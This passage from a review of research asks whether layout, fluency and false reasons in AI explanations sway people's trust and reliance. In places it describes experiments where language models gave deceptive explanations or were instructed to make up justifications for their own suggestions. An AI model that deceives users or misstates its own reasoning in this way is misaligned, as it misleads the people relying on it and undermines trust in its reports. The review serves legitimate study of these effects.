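Researchers don't seem to have directly tested whether people believe the same explanation more when it has headings, bullets or numbered steps than when it is in plain paragraphs. The idea that such layouts make an explanation more credible is therefore an inference from related results, which are mixed.

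The closest test of credibility, *Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (2023), found no effect. It presented text excerpts in an interface like ChatGPT's, in one like Wikipedia's and as raw text, and ratings of competence, trustworthiness, clarity and engagement barely differed. The study changed what surrounded the text but did not test how dividing up the text itself affects credibility.

Two of the error-finding experiments changed how the explanation itself was displayed. Coloured highlights made students accept more wrong answers, while interactive steps helped them locate errors. A layout that helps someone check an argument may also make the argument easier to accept without checking.

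Layout may also have influenced the results on persuasive wording. In the income prediction example that Marusich and colleagues print, the plain explanation is a numbered list with bold headings, while both persuasive versions are in paragraphs. If this example is typical, the list format could be one reason why people relied most on plain explanations. It is probably not the only reason, because the plain example for the student predictions is in paragraphs and reliance rose there too.

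People do say that they value clear answers. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, showed 21 crowdworkers pairs of AI answers, one of which was better sourced or more complete, and asked which they trusted more. People chose the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons at first, and in 165 after seeing truthful explanations of where the answers came from or what they left out. (The improvement is not surprising, since the explanation of a weak answer could state outright that it had no traceable origin. Six of the workers also made 180 of the 300 comparisons.)

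Workers often commented that they trusted the weaker answer because it was clear or gave practical advice. One praised an answer for naming specific resources. But Łajewska and Balog did not vary clarity or layout, so the comments are evidence of what people think influences them, which may differ from what does.

### Ease of reading and the look of rigour

There are two common ideas about why good presentation might mislead. One is that people mistake ease of reading for truth, because a claim that takes no effort to understand feels right. The other is that they mistake structure for rigour, because numbered steps look like careful work. Take this answer to the bathroom problem:

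1. The floor is 10 tiles wide and 20 tiles long.
2. Multiplying 10 by 20 gives 200.
3. The area is therefore 200 square feet.

Each step looks orderly, but the third treats tiles as square feet.

None of these experiments tests the first idea directly, which would require making the same claims harder to read and seeing whether people believed them less. *Lost Before Translation* comes closest, but its rewritten texts were also more assertive. Marusich and colleagues kept reading difficulty about equal, so it can't explain the differences they found between styles.

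The second idea is also untested. An experimenter could show the wrong bathroom solution as a list to some people and as a sentence to others, and do the same with a correct solution. If people mistake structure for rigour, they should accept the wrong solution more often when it is a list. If structure mainly helps them check the solution, the list should lead them to reject the wrong one more often and accept the correct one at least as often.

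### False reasons

A false explanation can also persuade because of what it claims, however it is presented. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, compared honest and deceptive explanations that did not differ significantly in length, sentiment or reading level. Their 589 participants rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), and could revise each rating after feedback from an AI system. Some people got only a label, "true" or "false", and others also got an explanation by GPT-3. The feedback was sometimes honest and sometimes deceptive. The paper's statistical model implies these average ratings after feedback:

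| Feedback | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Honest label | 1.68 | 3.62 |
| Honest label and explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 |
| Deceptive label | 2.39 | 2.61 |
| Deceptive label and explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 |

People still rated true headlines slightly higher than false ones when they saw only a deceptive label. Adding a deceptive explanation reversed this order, but most of the harm came from the label, which raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and cut belief in true ones by 1.01. The explanation added only 0.25 points to each effect. In a parallel experiment on trivia statements, explanations did not significantly change the effect of deceptive labels.

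Danry and colleagues also conclude that deceptive explanations are more persuasive than honest ones, because people changed their ratings more after reading the deceptive ones. But the larger change doesn't show that the false arguments were more convincing. Someone who already leans towards the truth has little room to move when an honest explanation agrees with them, and much more when a deceptive one contradicts them.

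Some readers noticed bad reasoning. People rated false headlines 0.35 points lower when a deceptive explanation did not logically support its conclusion than when it did. The explanation's logic made no significant difference to ratings of true headlines. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were, if anything, more easily persuaded that a false headline was true.

*Why Would You Suggest That?* (Sharma, Siu and colleagues, 2024) tested how people judge false accounts of a model's own reasons. In the study, 99 people imagined they were reporters using an AI assistant to choose a headline. Some suggestions came with an ordinary justification, and others with one that the model had been instructed to make up. When people rated the responses one at a time, their trust did not differ significantly between any of the 11 kinds of response. When they ranked responses side by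 side, they put those with made-up justifications lower.

The separate ratings are closer to ordinary use, but they don't prove that people trusted the two kinds equally, since a study of 99 people could miss a small difference. The rankings don't show that people can recognise an unfaithful explanation, because even the ordinary justifications may not have accurately described the model's reasoning, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge.

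In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) coined the term "bogus explanations" for plausible explanations with no connection to how an AI made its prediction. They asked 80 people to guess whether old Eurovision songs had finished first or last, then showed them the predictions of a simulated AI that was right half the time. Half of the participants also saw explanations that ChatGPT had written around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics.

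Seven of the 40 people who saw explanations switched to the AI's answer at least once, compared with 10 of the 40 who didn't see them. Chance could easily produce this difference, so the study doesn't show that bogus explanations make people less likely to switch. Both groups had little reason to switch, because their first guesses were right more often than the AI (70% of the time in the group with explanations and 63% in the group without). Participants also did not seem to realize that the explanations were bogus. Some explanations praised the singer's delivery, although the AI had supposedly received only the lyrics, the artist's name and the country, and no participant remarked on this.

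### Why ratings and decisions can differ

The group that saw bogus explanations reported more trust in the Eurovision AI than the group that didn't, even though fewer people in it had followed the AI. Median trust was −0.22 with the explanations and −0.55 without them, on a scale from −2 to 2. Only 31 people completed this questionnaire, so this mismatch between trust and behaviour could be due to chance.

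*PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that links each claim in an AI's answer about research papers to its evidence. The 26 participants reported significantly less trust in the model when they used the interface, but their reliance on the model did not change significantly. One possible explanation given in the paper is that people became more sceptical of the model but trusted the interface that exposed its errors. Similarly, the smoothed texts in *Lost Before Translation* gained credibility without a matching change in what readers intended to do.

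This matters for the other studies because many measured only opinions. Danry and colleagues, Sharma and colleagues, Łajewska and Balog, and *Do You Trust ChatGPT?* recorded beliefs, ratings or preferences. The length effect concerns people's estimates of whether the model was right, not how often they followed it. Marusich and colleagues did measure decisions and found that a more persuasive style did not increase reliance.

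*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gives the clearest case of people preferring explanations that were less helpful for spotting errors. Participants looked at pictures of meals and decided whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. A simulated AI that was right 75% of the time gave a recommendation, along with either a list of the main ingredients it had recognised or pictures of four meals it considered similar. People trusted and preferred the ingredient lists, but they recognised the AI's errors better with the similar meals. In one case, the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and comparing the pictures exposed the mistake.

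In a separate experiment, Buçinca and colleagues asked people to predict the AI's decision instead of making their own, and people trusted and preferred the similar meals. This reversal also suggests that simulatability tests can mislead, because they make people attend to an explanation they might ignore when making their own decision.

Buçinca and colleagues argue that people avoid mental effort when they can, so they may prefer an explanation that doesn't make them think. A trust rating also usually covers a whole session rather than the single answer a person has to decide on. Someone can reasonably trust a model that is right 75% of the time and still need to notice when it mislabels churros as fries.
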